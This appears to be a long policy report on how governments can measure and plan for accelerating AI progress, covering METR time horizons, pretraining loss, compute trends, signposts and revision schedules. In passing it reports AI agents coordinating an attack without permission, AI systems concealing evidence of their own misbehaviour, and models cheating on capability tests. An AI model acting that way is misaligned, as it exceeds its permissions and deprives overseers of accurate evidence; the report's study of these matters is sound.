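The invented hospital costs show how much this can matter. Suppose an official averages each plan's cost over all the scenarios in a set, which treats the scenarios as equally likely.

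| Scenarios in the set | Wait | Prepare in stages | Crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slow, one continued, one fast | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Two slow, two continued, one fast | 28 | 13 | 23 |
| One slow, one continued, four fast | 70 | 29 | 18 |

The middle row has the same mix of speeds as GO-Science's set. The last row has four fast scenarios, which a planner might include to find out how access, adoption and control affect a policy. The cost of each plan in each kind of future and the evidence about AI haven't changed, but the official would now choose the crash programme, only because the set contains more fast scenarios.

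The largest-regret rule avoids this problem, since a second copy of a scenario doesn't change any plan's largest regret. But it is very sensitive to the most extreme scenario in the set, so whoever decides how fast the fastest scenario is, or how much damage it would cause, may effectively decide the policy.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that adding probabilities brings back the forecasting problem. But a finance ministry can't pay for all 65 response capabilities, and it has no good reason to spend as much on a future with a 1 in 1,000 chance as on an equally damaging one with a 1 in 5 chance. Refusing to give probabilities also protects planners from being proved wrong.

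A reasonable compromise is to publish the scenarios without probabilities, as GO-Science does, and require any department that makes a spending decision to state the break-even points. For the hospital plan, these are 1 in 13 and 1 in 2. Two advisers who put the chance of fast progress at 15% and 45% would approve the same budget, because both estimates fall between those points. An adviser who puts it at 60% would favour a different budget, so the department would have to resolve that disagreement before spending the money.

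## Which measurements would show that progress has sped up?

With the invented hospital costs, a crash programme becomes the cheaper choice once the chance of fast progress exceeds 50%. An adviser who now puts that chance at 20% should decide in advance which measurements would raise their estimate above 50%. Planners call such a measurement a signpost because it shows which scenario is coming about.

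Measurements of AI progress tend to change in a rough order. A company buys chips, trains a model, tests it, uses it in its own research and then sells it. Employers adopt it later, and jobs change after that. The early measurements give a government more time, but they are weaker evidence of what will happen to hospitals or programmers. Governments don't see the measurements in that order, because companies keep some of the earliest ones private.

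| Signpost | Source | Delay before outsiders see a change | Known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and investment | Epoch AI's estimates from chip sales | A few months | Misses better software |
| Pretraining loss | AI companies' own records | Nine months for OpenAI's change of pace in 2026 | Misses all later stages of training |
| Benchmark scores | Developers and independent testers | Days or weeks after release, longer for unreleased models | The best models approach full marks |
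| Time horizons | METR | Weeks to two months after release, and METR skips some models | Too few long tasks |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Company reports and staff surveys | Until a company chooses to publish | More code isn't always more progress |
| Adoption and revenue | Company accounts and business surveys | Months after release | Totals can speed up when no single company has |
| Jobs | National labour statistics | About a month for the figures, perhaps years for the effect | Recessions move them too |
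| Incidents | Companies and outside investigators | Days to months | Counts rise when people use more AI or look harder |

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence so far that progress at an AI company has sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The scores covered unreleased models, which METR didn't try itself.

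METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent growth ÷ earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
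| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Changing the assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are gives a wider range, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The figure for all developers, 1.4 times the old pace, may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, so that some of its apparent speed-up was catching up, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A ministry that cares about the best available AI, whoever makes it, should take the 1.4 figure seriously. At that pace, the rough calculation puts reliable month-long projects in December 2027, instead of the August 2027 it gave for a doubled pace.

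Most of the METR team still judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, partly because of evidence that the public can't see. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind its main conclusions, on the grounds that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Preferring METR's figure of two to the 1.4 therefore means trusting METR's judgement more than its published data.

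The redactions about the future probably matter most to planners. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A government choosing between a scenario of continued acceleration and one where progress settles at a new pace would want to examine the analysis behind that finding, but the public version omits it.

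METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. The cause matters because better AI can help build its successor, whereas a company that sped up by hiring must keep hiring to speed up again.

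Anthropic's public statements were less informative than its internal ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That wording could have described even a slight speed-up, but Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

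### Faster at the desk, faster in the lab

Measures of how much AI helps individual researchers give much larger numbers. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. METR estimates a factor of about two for the models themselves.

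All three figures can be right. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can at most double the speed of the research. An experiment that someone sets up in an afternoon may also wait weeks for computing power, or produce no useful result.

METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code output implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's productivity. Others at METR objected, for example, that a team can use the extra code to test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, its wording and how hard it is for people to judge their own speed-up.

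The most useful figure would be the share of research tasks that AI completes without help, measured the same way every quarter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* confirms that the company is delegating a growing share of development to AI. A government would need to know the share itself, using a definition that stays the same as the work changes.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it hasn't seen. For each token, or word fragment, analysts take the probability *p* that the model gave to the one that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens:

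*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A perfect predictor would have a loss (*L*) of zero. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability each model assigned to the correct token is *e* to the power of −*L*, or 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.

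*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November, reports the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki proposed loss as a measure that developers could share when setting safety standards, and accepted that publishing it would help competitors. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

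OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

But AI as a whole isn't improving seven times as fast. The ratio is so large partly because the earlier line was nearly flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The company got most of its gains from later stages of training, especially from teaching models to reason before they answer, which this measure doesn't capture. A ministry that watched only the loss would have thought OpenAI had stalled. Over the same period, the best time horizon of OpenAI's models grew nearly ninetyfold, from the four minutes that Understanding AI gives for GPT-4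 to almost six hours.

Part of the steep fall in 2026 also only returned the score to an earlier level, since GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, a larger model from the year before. The measurement may also be flawed. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the score if nobody corrects for it. If AI wrote some of the code in the sample, newer models might predict it better for reasons unrelated to their ability.

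Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact, and the later fall does seem too large to dismiss. Still, the evidence that OpenAI's pretraining changed direction is much stronger than the evidence for any particular multiple. As Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, although the two have moved together well. Comparing companies would be harder, because each splits text differently and trains on different data, but each company's own record would still show whether it had sped up.

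### Slower growth in new chips

The supply of computing power hasn't accelerated in the same way. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates for Epoch AI that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than during a surge in 2023. An official who relied mainly on chip sales would have concluded that AI progress was slowing.

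Although chip sales are growing more slowly, total installed computing capacity is very large and still rising. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to about that rate. It may already have done so, since Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts it at 2.6-fold over the latest year. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over that year, so measuring only raw computing power understates the growth in how much work the chips can do.

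Software accounts for the progress that computing power doesn't explain. What a company can achieve depends roughly on its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Suppose computing power had been growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, and those rates change to 2.5-fold and eightfold. The product then grows 20-fold a year instead of 12-fold. These numbers are invented, but METR found that training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that something like this happened there.

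Growth in chip sales slowed in 2024, well before the changes of pace at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the slowdown is poor evidence against either. It may be better evidence about how long those changes can last, because chips could become the bottleneck if research needs ever larger experiments. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output already seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A shortage could slow adoption first, by raising prices, while the companies keep enough computing power for their own research.

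### When the test runs out of hard tasks

METR's time horizon estimates became less reliable in 2026. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and this curve is reliable when the model fails many of the tasks. When the model passes most of them, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

The formula for the horizon shows how little a doubling then changes. With a slope β of 0.77, which is typical of earlier models, the chances of success are:

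| Task length | 40-hour horizon | 80-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 78% | 85% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 63% |

METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If all of them took exactly eight hours, the weaker model would pass about 24 and the stronger one 26 or 27, so a doubling of the time horizon would add two or three successes. Cheating at the rate METR found earlier in the year would account for about four of the weaker model's 24 successes.

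The confidence intervals reflect this. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview spans almost a year of progress at one doubling every 129 days. Modelling choices matter less, since the corrections of 20 to 30% that METR's own check suggested amount to one to two months of progress.

A test that has run out of hard tasks can also make progress seem to have stalled, because scores can't rise much further. Gaps in the record have a similar effect. When METR updated its chart in May, it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and it warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the best models. A ministry looking for signs of a slowdown should therefore check that the test could have detected an improvement.

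Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and Kinniment and colleagues used some in November. But such tasks are slow and expensive to calibrate. Timing five people on a month-long project takes 835 hours of skilled work, and better models may be available before they finish.

Combined indexes stay useful for longer because their harder benchmarks can still register progress after models master the easy ones. But they only delay saturation, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR found Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly saturated as well. Pretraining loss has no pass mark, so it should stay informative for longer, though only about what it measures.

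A government could also track how much it costs to use AI for a difficult real-world task. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. A cyber agency could repeat the test every quarter with new software and new models. The price can keep falling long after the success rate reaches 100%, and hospital managers can understand it.

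The number of discoveries is another possible replacement. METR's *Notes* lists an August study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush on whether language models had sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Unsolved problems won't run out, but the count depends on which ones people choose to work on and how much they spend. A company can also create a spike unrelated to the pace of progress by saving up hundreds of results and releasing them on one day.

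### Ruling out a false alarm

An apparent acceleration may come from a change in the test. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January update, compares the old headline rate of about 3.3-fold growth a year with about tenfold for 2025 models. But METR had changed its tasks at the same time, which by itself raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half. Comparing GPT-5's old score with a later model's new one would therefore have overstated progress by almost three months. Analysts can avoid this error by running several models on both versions of the test and comparing growth only within one version.

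A single outstanding model can also look like a new trend. Suppose one model puts AI six months ahead of the old trend. Half a year later, the lead will still be six months if the model was a one-off jump, but it will have grown to a year if the pace has doubled. An analyst therefore needs later models to tell a jump from a faster pace, and should also check whether progress still appears to have sped up when the best model is left out.

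Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos, an idea that its public models alone could have supported. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is good evidence against a fluke, but it doesn't show how much of the speed-up was Anthropic recovering from a slow period before late 2025.

The speedup may also be limited to tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of ability, around the time companies began training models to reason. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused on that kind of task in training.

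Human review is a useful check on automatic scores. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. METR (2025) had earlier found that such code very rarely passed manual review on a small set of real tasks. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but a government could fund the same reviewers to judge new models on similar work every few months.

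### Signs outside the laboratory

Revenue is the earliest economic signpost, since companies know within weeks whether customers are paying. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Combined growth could accelerate like this without any company growing faster than before. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

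A simple example produces almost the same figures. One company starts with revenue of 9 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and multiplies it by ten every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes. An analyst should therefore look at each company separately before treating the total as a signpost.

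Employment figures come too late to warn a labour ministry that needs a year or more to open a retraining scheme. Firms that stop hiring junior programmers may barely affect the unemployment rate at first, so the ministry would do better to watch advertised vacancies and the number of new graduates finding work. A fall in either wouldn't by itself show that AI was the cause, but the ministry could compare occupations where people use AI heavily with similar ones where they don't, since a recession should affect both.

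Incidents are better evidence that a new ability exists than of how fast it is growing. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that AI systems could coordinate without permission, but a single event can't establish a rate. Incident counts rise as people use more AI, and they can miss the most capable systems. METR's *Updates* includes an October warning that AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, so a year with few reported incidents could reflect either better safety or better concealment.

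### Waiting for a second signal

A sensible rule for expensive decisions is to require two independent kinds of measurement. Two benchmark scores are not independent, because the same training methods can raise both, and a benchmark index and a time horizon are not independent either. Pretraining loss and a benchmark index share fewer faults, especially if they come from different companies.

The value of independence can be worked out from the adviser's 20%. Suppose each kind of measurement would indicate a speed-up 75% of the time if fast progress were coming, and 25% of the time if it weren't. After one positive signal, the chance of fast progress is

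(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) ≈ 43%

A second, independent signal raises the chance of fast progress to 69%, which is enough to justify the crash programme in the hospital example. If the second measurement only repeats the first, the chance stays at 43%. Requiring two independent signals also cuts the risk of a false alarm from 25% to about 6%, but both signals would appear in only 56% of the futures in which fast progress was coming.

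By late November 2026, the public evidence met this standard for work that a computer can check. METR's benchmark analysis showed a speed-up at Anthropic, and the pretraining record showed one at OpenAI. The companies supplied both sets of data and METR analysed them, so the two results aren't fully independent. For work that needs human judgement, there is still no second signal of similar quality.

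METR published its measurement of Mythos Preview on 8 May, and the second signal, OpenAI's loss record, came more than six months later, on 22 November. In that time, the time horizon would have grown about threefold at the recent rate and more than eightfold at twice that rate. If the government had started its 15-month project to set up a testing team in May, the team would have been ready in August 2027, when AI at the doubled pace would be able to complete month-long projects reliably. If the project started in late November, the team would be ready in February 2028.

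OpenAI's loss had begun to fall faster in February, so a government with access to the figures could have had both signals by May. Most of this delay was therefore not due to measurement. The testing team also didn't need to wait for either signal before starting staged preparation. In the hospital example, that is worth its cost once the chance of fast progress exceeds 1 in 13 (about 8%), and the adviser put the chance at 20% before any signal arrived. The two-signal rule suits measures that are expensive and hard to undo, such as rebuilding every hospital's defences at once.

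## How should an assessment be revised as evidence arrives?

New measurements of AI progress help a ministry only if somebody uses them to update the assessment on which its plans are based. The people responsible for an assessment can revise it on fixed dates, when a particular event happens, or continuously. Recent assessments include examples of all three, with gaps between versions of two weeks to more than two years.

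### Calendar, trigger or continuous revision

GO-Science replaces its whole set of scenarios at once. It built the first set for the November 2023 summit, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. In the new edition, GO-Science notes that METR's 50% time horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. During that rise of about 180-fold, departments were still using scenarios written before it began.

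The *International AI Safety Report* is a yearly scientific review by more than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first edition came out in January 2025. By October its leaders had decided that they couldn't wait for the second. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained why in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Models that reason step by step had gone from a novelty to a standard product, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25%. Most of these gains came without larger training runs, so a government that tracked only their size would have missed them.

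A second update, on safety measures, followed in November. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) records that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, though it was not yet known how well they worked. The next full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). After nine months without an update, readers had therefore received three publications in less than four months.

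The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* is a "living outlook" covering the next 36 months. It gives a 5% chance that progress plateaus, 50% that it continues at its present pace and 45% that it accelerates. The institute promises a full revision every year, new readings every quarter and a monthly scan for important events. It will also review the evidence within two weeks of any of eight listed events.

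The table compares these delays with the growth in AI's time horizon at one doubling every 129 days.

| | Delay | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| UK scenarios, from first set to its publication | 17 months | 16-fold |
| UK scenarios, from first set to its replacement | 31 months | 160-fold |
| Safety Report, from first edition to first update | 9 months | 4-fold |
| Safety Report, from first edition to second | 12 months | 7-fold |
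| Living outlook, between quarterly updates | 3 months | 1.6-fold |
| Living outlook, response to a listed event | 2 weeks | 1.1-fold |

A recently published report can still contain old figures. GO-Science in June 2026 and IFP in August both gave a doubling time of about seven months, although METR had reported a much faster recent rate in January. The institute last updated its living outlook on 6 August but kept the March version number, v1.0, even though its own rules require a new number for each quarterly update. Readers can't tell what changed in August, and by early December almost a full doubling time had passed since that update.

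Relying on listed events alone would also bias an assessment towards fast progress. Five of the institute's eight events would raise the probability of acceleration, and only two would raise the probability of a plateau. A slowdown is harder to notice than a breakthrough because it mostly consists of things not happening. To detect one, the list would need entries such as "no model has raised the best time horizon for nine months". A review on a fixed date makes this easier, because somebody has to look at the figures even when nothing has happened.

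Continuous revision avoids both problems, but departments that test their plans against different versions can't compare results, and an official who follows every new model may overreact, as Cotra probably did in February 2026. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies combine triggers set in advance with a review every three or six months. At the recent rate, the time horizon grows 1.6-fold in three months and 2.7-fold in six, so a three-month review is better for the figures. The scenario stories take much longer to rewrite and can usually wait for the annual edition, unless an event contradicts one of them.

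### What flood planners do

Flood planners have faced a similar problem for decades. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, a large barrier takes decades to plan and build, and one built too early may be the wrong size. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for handling this. Planners list the possible actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop working. They then map which actions could follow which. They begin with actions that leave several later options open, and monitor indicators, called signposts, to learn when to switch.

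The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan protects London in this way. The Thames Barrier has held back tidal surges since the 1980s, but the sea will eventually rise too far for it. The agency is maintaining and raising the existing defences for now, while keeping open the choice between improving the barrier and building a new one. It tracks indicators such as sea level and the condition of the flood walls. It plans to choose by 2040 so that the new defences can be working by 2070.

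Suppose a flood wall will be too low once the sea has risen 40 cm, the sea rises 8 mm a year, and a new wall takes 25 years to build. The sea will rise 20 cm during construction, so the trigger for starting work has to be a rise of 20 cm.

AI's time horizon grows exponentially, so the trigger has to be much further below the dangerous level:

trigger = level at which the policy is needed ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

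The month-long project, which needs an 80% time horizon of 167 hours, is again the example. The first project below is an invented six-month one, and the last three come from the stress test.

| | Lead time | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 129 days | Trigger at twice that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts for access to AI models | 6 months | 63 hours | 24 hours |
| Testing team with borrowed staff | 15 months | 14 hours | 74 minutes |
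| Statute, on the faster schedule | 24 months | 3.3 hours | 4 minutes |
| Statute, on the original schedule | 42 months | 10 minutes | under 1 second |

The best 80% horizon in November 2026 was probably about eight hours. If the recent pace continues, the government must start on the team within four months and on the contracts within about a year. It has already missed both triggers for the statute. At twice the pace, only the contracts can still wait, and only briefly. With a trigger of under a second, no amount of monitoring would have given enough warning for a 42-month project, so the only remedy is to shorten it.

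The trigger should also allow for late results. METR can take up to two months to publish a measurement, and adding that to the team's 15 months lowers their trigger from 14 hours to about 10. The doubling time can also change, and whoever revises the assessment has to recalculate every trigger when it does.

A government can also map its options as the flood planners did. It could begin with voluntary access to new models, move to contracts if companies become less cooperative or the trigger is near, and end with the statute. Each step should keep the next one possible. A ten-year contract to run one fixed set of tests would be a bad first step, because the best models could pass every test within a year or two, when the money would already be committed.

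### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer might promise that if a model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon, it won't be released without specified safeguards. People who disagree about timing can still agree to this, because someone who expects the ability to take 20 years gives up almost nothing, while someone who expects it next year gets the protection. IFP hopes that specific thresholds will make similar compromises possible over automated AI research. Xavier wants public bodies to use the same approach for their own AI systems, so that meeting a condition automatically triggers tighter access, independent review or suspension.

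These promises can fail because the parties dispute whether the condition has been met. In August 2026, IFP found that Anthropic's benchmarks showed a new, faster trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up. Anthropic's figures would have triggered a promise to act "if AI progress speeds up", but Epoch AI's would not.

Even a precise number may not settle the matter. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating by the model. If a government had set a threshold of 40 hours, OpenAI could have quoted the lowest figure and its critics the highest. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the model's first release to trusted partners while the government assessed what it could do. The government had earlier asked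 Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities.

The same dispute could arise over a newer proposal. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next leading model by six weeks, to January. The company has also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before "significantly more capable" models help to improve future ones. Companies would surely disagree about which models that phrase covers. The proposed wait is half to two-thirds of the recent doubling time, which is long enough for one quarterly revision of an assessment but not for setting up a testing team.

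One way to settle disputes is to decide beforehand who has to prove what. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Bengio and colleagues point out that the companies could neither prove that their models were dangerous nor rule it out. In effect, doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards. A government could adopt the same rule for measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as a month of restricted access. It should require positive evidence of danger before taking more burdensome measures. Otherwise it would act on many false alarms, because it is hard to prove that a very capable model can't do something.

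A commitment should also specify the test and its version, who runs it, how cheating affects the score, and how many days the parties have to object. These details prevent a dispute over scoring from delaying the response until the danger has passed, though the parties may still disagree about what the test means.

### How far should one result move the odds?

A new result can make some scenarios more likely and others less, though it rarely proves that one is coming. An adviser can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each probability should change. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of slow progress at 30%, continued progress at 50% and fast progress at 20%. A new model then does very well on a fresh set of long tasks. The adviser judges the probability of such a result to be 0.1 under slow progress, 0.3 under continued progress and 0.6 under fast progress.

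The adviser multiplies each starting share by the probability of the result, then divides each product by their total, 0.30, so the new shares add up to 100%.

| | Slow | Continued | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Probability of the result | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| New share | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Share if the adviser counts the result twice | 2.5% | 37.5% | 60% |

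The chance of fast progress doubles, but continued progress remains the most likely outcome. If the adviser then reads about the same result somewhere else and applies the rule again, the chance of fast progress appears to rise to 60% (last row), even though there is no new evidence.

This mistake is easy to make with AI. The Safety Report's leaders cited a study of how long a task AI can complete, the OECD built its four paths on METR's time horizons, and Xavier drew on both the Safety Report and the OECD. An official who read all three might think they had independently found rapid progress in software, when the evidence came from the same kind of test. Before updating the assessment, the official should trace each claim to the original measurement.

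Double counting can also change a decision. With the invented hospital costs and the starting shares, preparing in stages has an expected cost of 13.5 and the crash programme 22. Counting the result once changes these to 20.5 and 19, which are so close that a small change in the assumed costs would reverse their order. (The crash programme can now have the lower expected cost at 40% because the earlier break-even point of one in two left out the continued-progress case.) If the adviser counts the result twice, the figures become 27 and 17, making a doubtful case for rebuilding every hospital's defences look clear.

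The adviser also has to update on disappointing results. If the model had done badly, the same judgements would have raised the chance of slow progress from 30% to 39% and cut the chance of fast progress from 20% to 11%. Advisers who adjust their estimates only after impressive results will drift towards expecting fast progress, whatever the actual pace.

GO-Science and the OECD publish no probabilities for their scenarios, but they could still publish how much more likely a result is under one scenario than another. In this example, they would report that the result was six times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, and twice as likely under fast progress as under continued progress. Each department could apply those ratios to its own starting probabilities. A finance ministry that began with 5% for fast progress, 45% for slow and 50% for continued would raise its probability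 of fast progress to 13%. It would still disagree with the adviser, but both would have moved in the same direction for the same reason, and they could argue about the ratios separately from the starting probabilities.

The appliedAI Institute publishes probabilities and promises to explain any change of more than five percentage points. It should measure each change from the last figure it explained. Otherwise it could raise a probability by four points a quarter for a year, 16 points in all, without giving a reason. The institute also gives a plateau a probability of only 5%, which puts little weight on the sceptics' view. Evidence ten times as likely under a plateau as under the other two outcomes would raise that figure only to about 34%.

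### The UK's 2030 markers in December 2026

GO-Science describes what AI will be able to do by 2030 if progress slows, continues or takes off. Anyone can check these descriptions against AI's actual abilities before then. The table compares six descriptions from the middle path, in which progress continues, with AI in December 2026.

| Marker for 2030 | December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI far outperforms experts in mathematics | Met | Solutions to several of the field's most famous problems |
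| AI writes all code | Partly met | AI writes most code at leading AI companies, but people still write some |
| AI completes tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer | Partly met | Large software rewrites under supervision; a time horizon of about a work week at 50% reliability |
| AI improves from experience through stored knowledge and regular automated retraining | Not met | Products have memory, but new methods for continual learning were still in research in August |
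| Robots do some tasks around people and in changing conditions | Partly met | Driverless taxis work on city streets, but humanoid robots mainly work in factories |
| Errors are rare enough for people to trust AI | Not met | Agents inside OpenAI finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided |

The evidence is strongest in mathematics. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Later that month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two large grids of numbers grows with their size. The answer differed from the one many researchers expected (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional spaces. The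 main result comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026).

The software evidence is nearly as striking. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

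Formal proofs and rewrites of existing software both suit AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof, and the old program shows exactly what its replacement has to do. A ministry building a new benefits system has no correct program to copy, and has to settle what the rules mean before anyone can write the code. An engineer was also in charge of the rewrites throughout. The rewrites are good evidence that AI can do months of checkable software work under supervision, but not that it can run a month-long project in a hospital or a court.

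The evidence on learning and robots is older, and a new product could already have made it outdated. GO-Science's mid-2026 baseline is that models can store notes about past conversations but have no natural way to keep learning from experience. Retraining can also make them lose earlier skills. The appliedAI Institute reports more than 99% accuracy from Figure AI's robots at a BMW factory, but much weaker results in homes and hospitals. Humanoid robots also run for only one to four hours on a battery.

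We can't tell from these six verdicts which UK scenario is coming, partly because some markers barely differ between scenarios. On the slow path, AI already writes "nearly all code" and beats experts in fields where a computer can check the answers. On the middle path, it writes "all code" and beats experts in mathematics too. Under Bayes' rule, a result that is almost equally likely on both paths should hardly change the odds between them. The length of tasks AI can complete is a more useful marker because it ranges from days on the slow path to a month or longer on the middle one and any length in Take-Off. Continual learning and the share of AI research that AI does also differ clearly between scenarios.

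The proofs do contradict one part of the slow path. The lowest level on GO-Science's capability scale is AI that supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs on its own. AI had passed that level in mathematics less than six months after the scenarios appeared. Slow Burn and Open Frontier therefore need revising on mathematics, though their descriptions of medicine, management and most other work could still turn out to be right.

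### A protocol for revisions

One named official should be responsible for the assessment and have the authority to issue a new version without reconvening every expert who worked on the first. Each version should give its release date and the date of its latest evidence. Readers could then easily see that a June 2026 version is four months behind if its latest evidence is February's time horizon.

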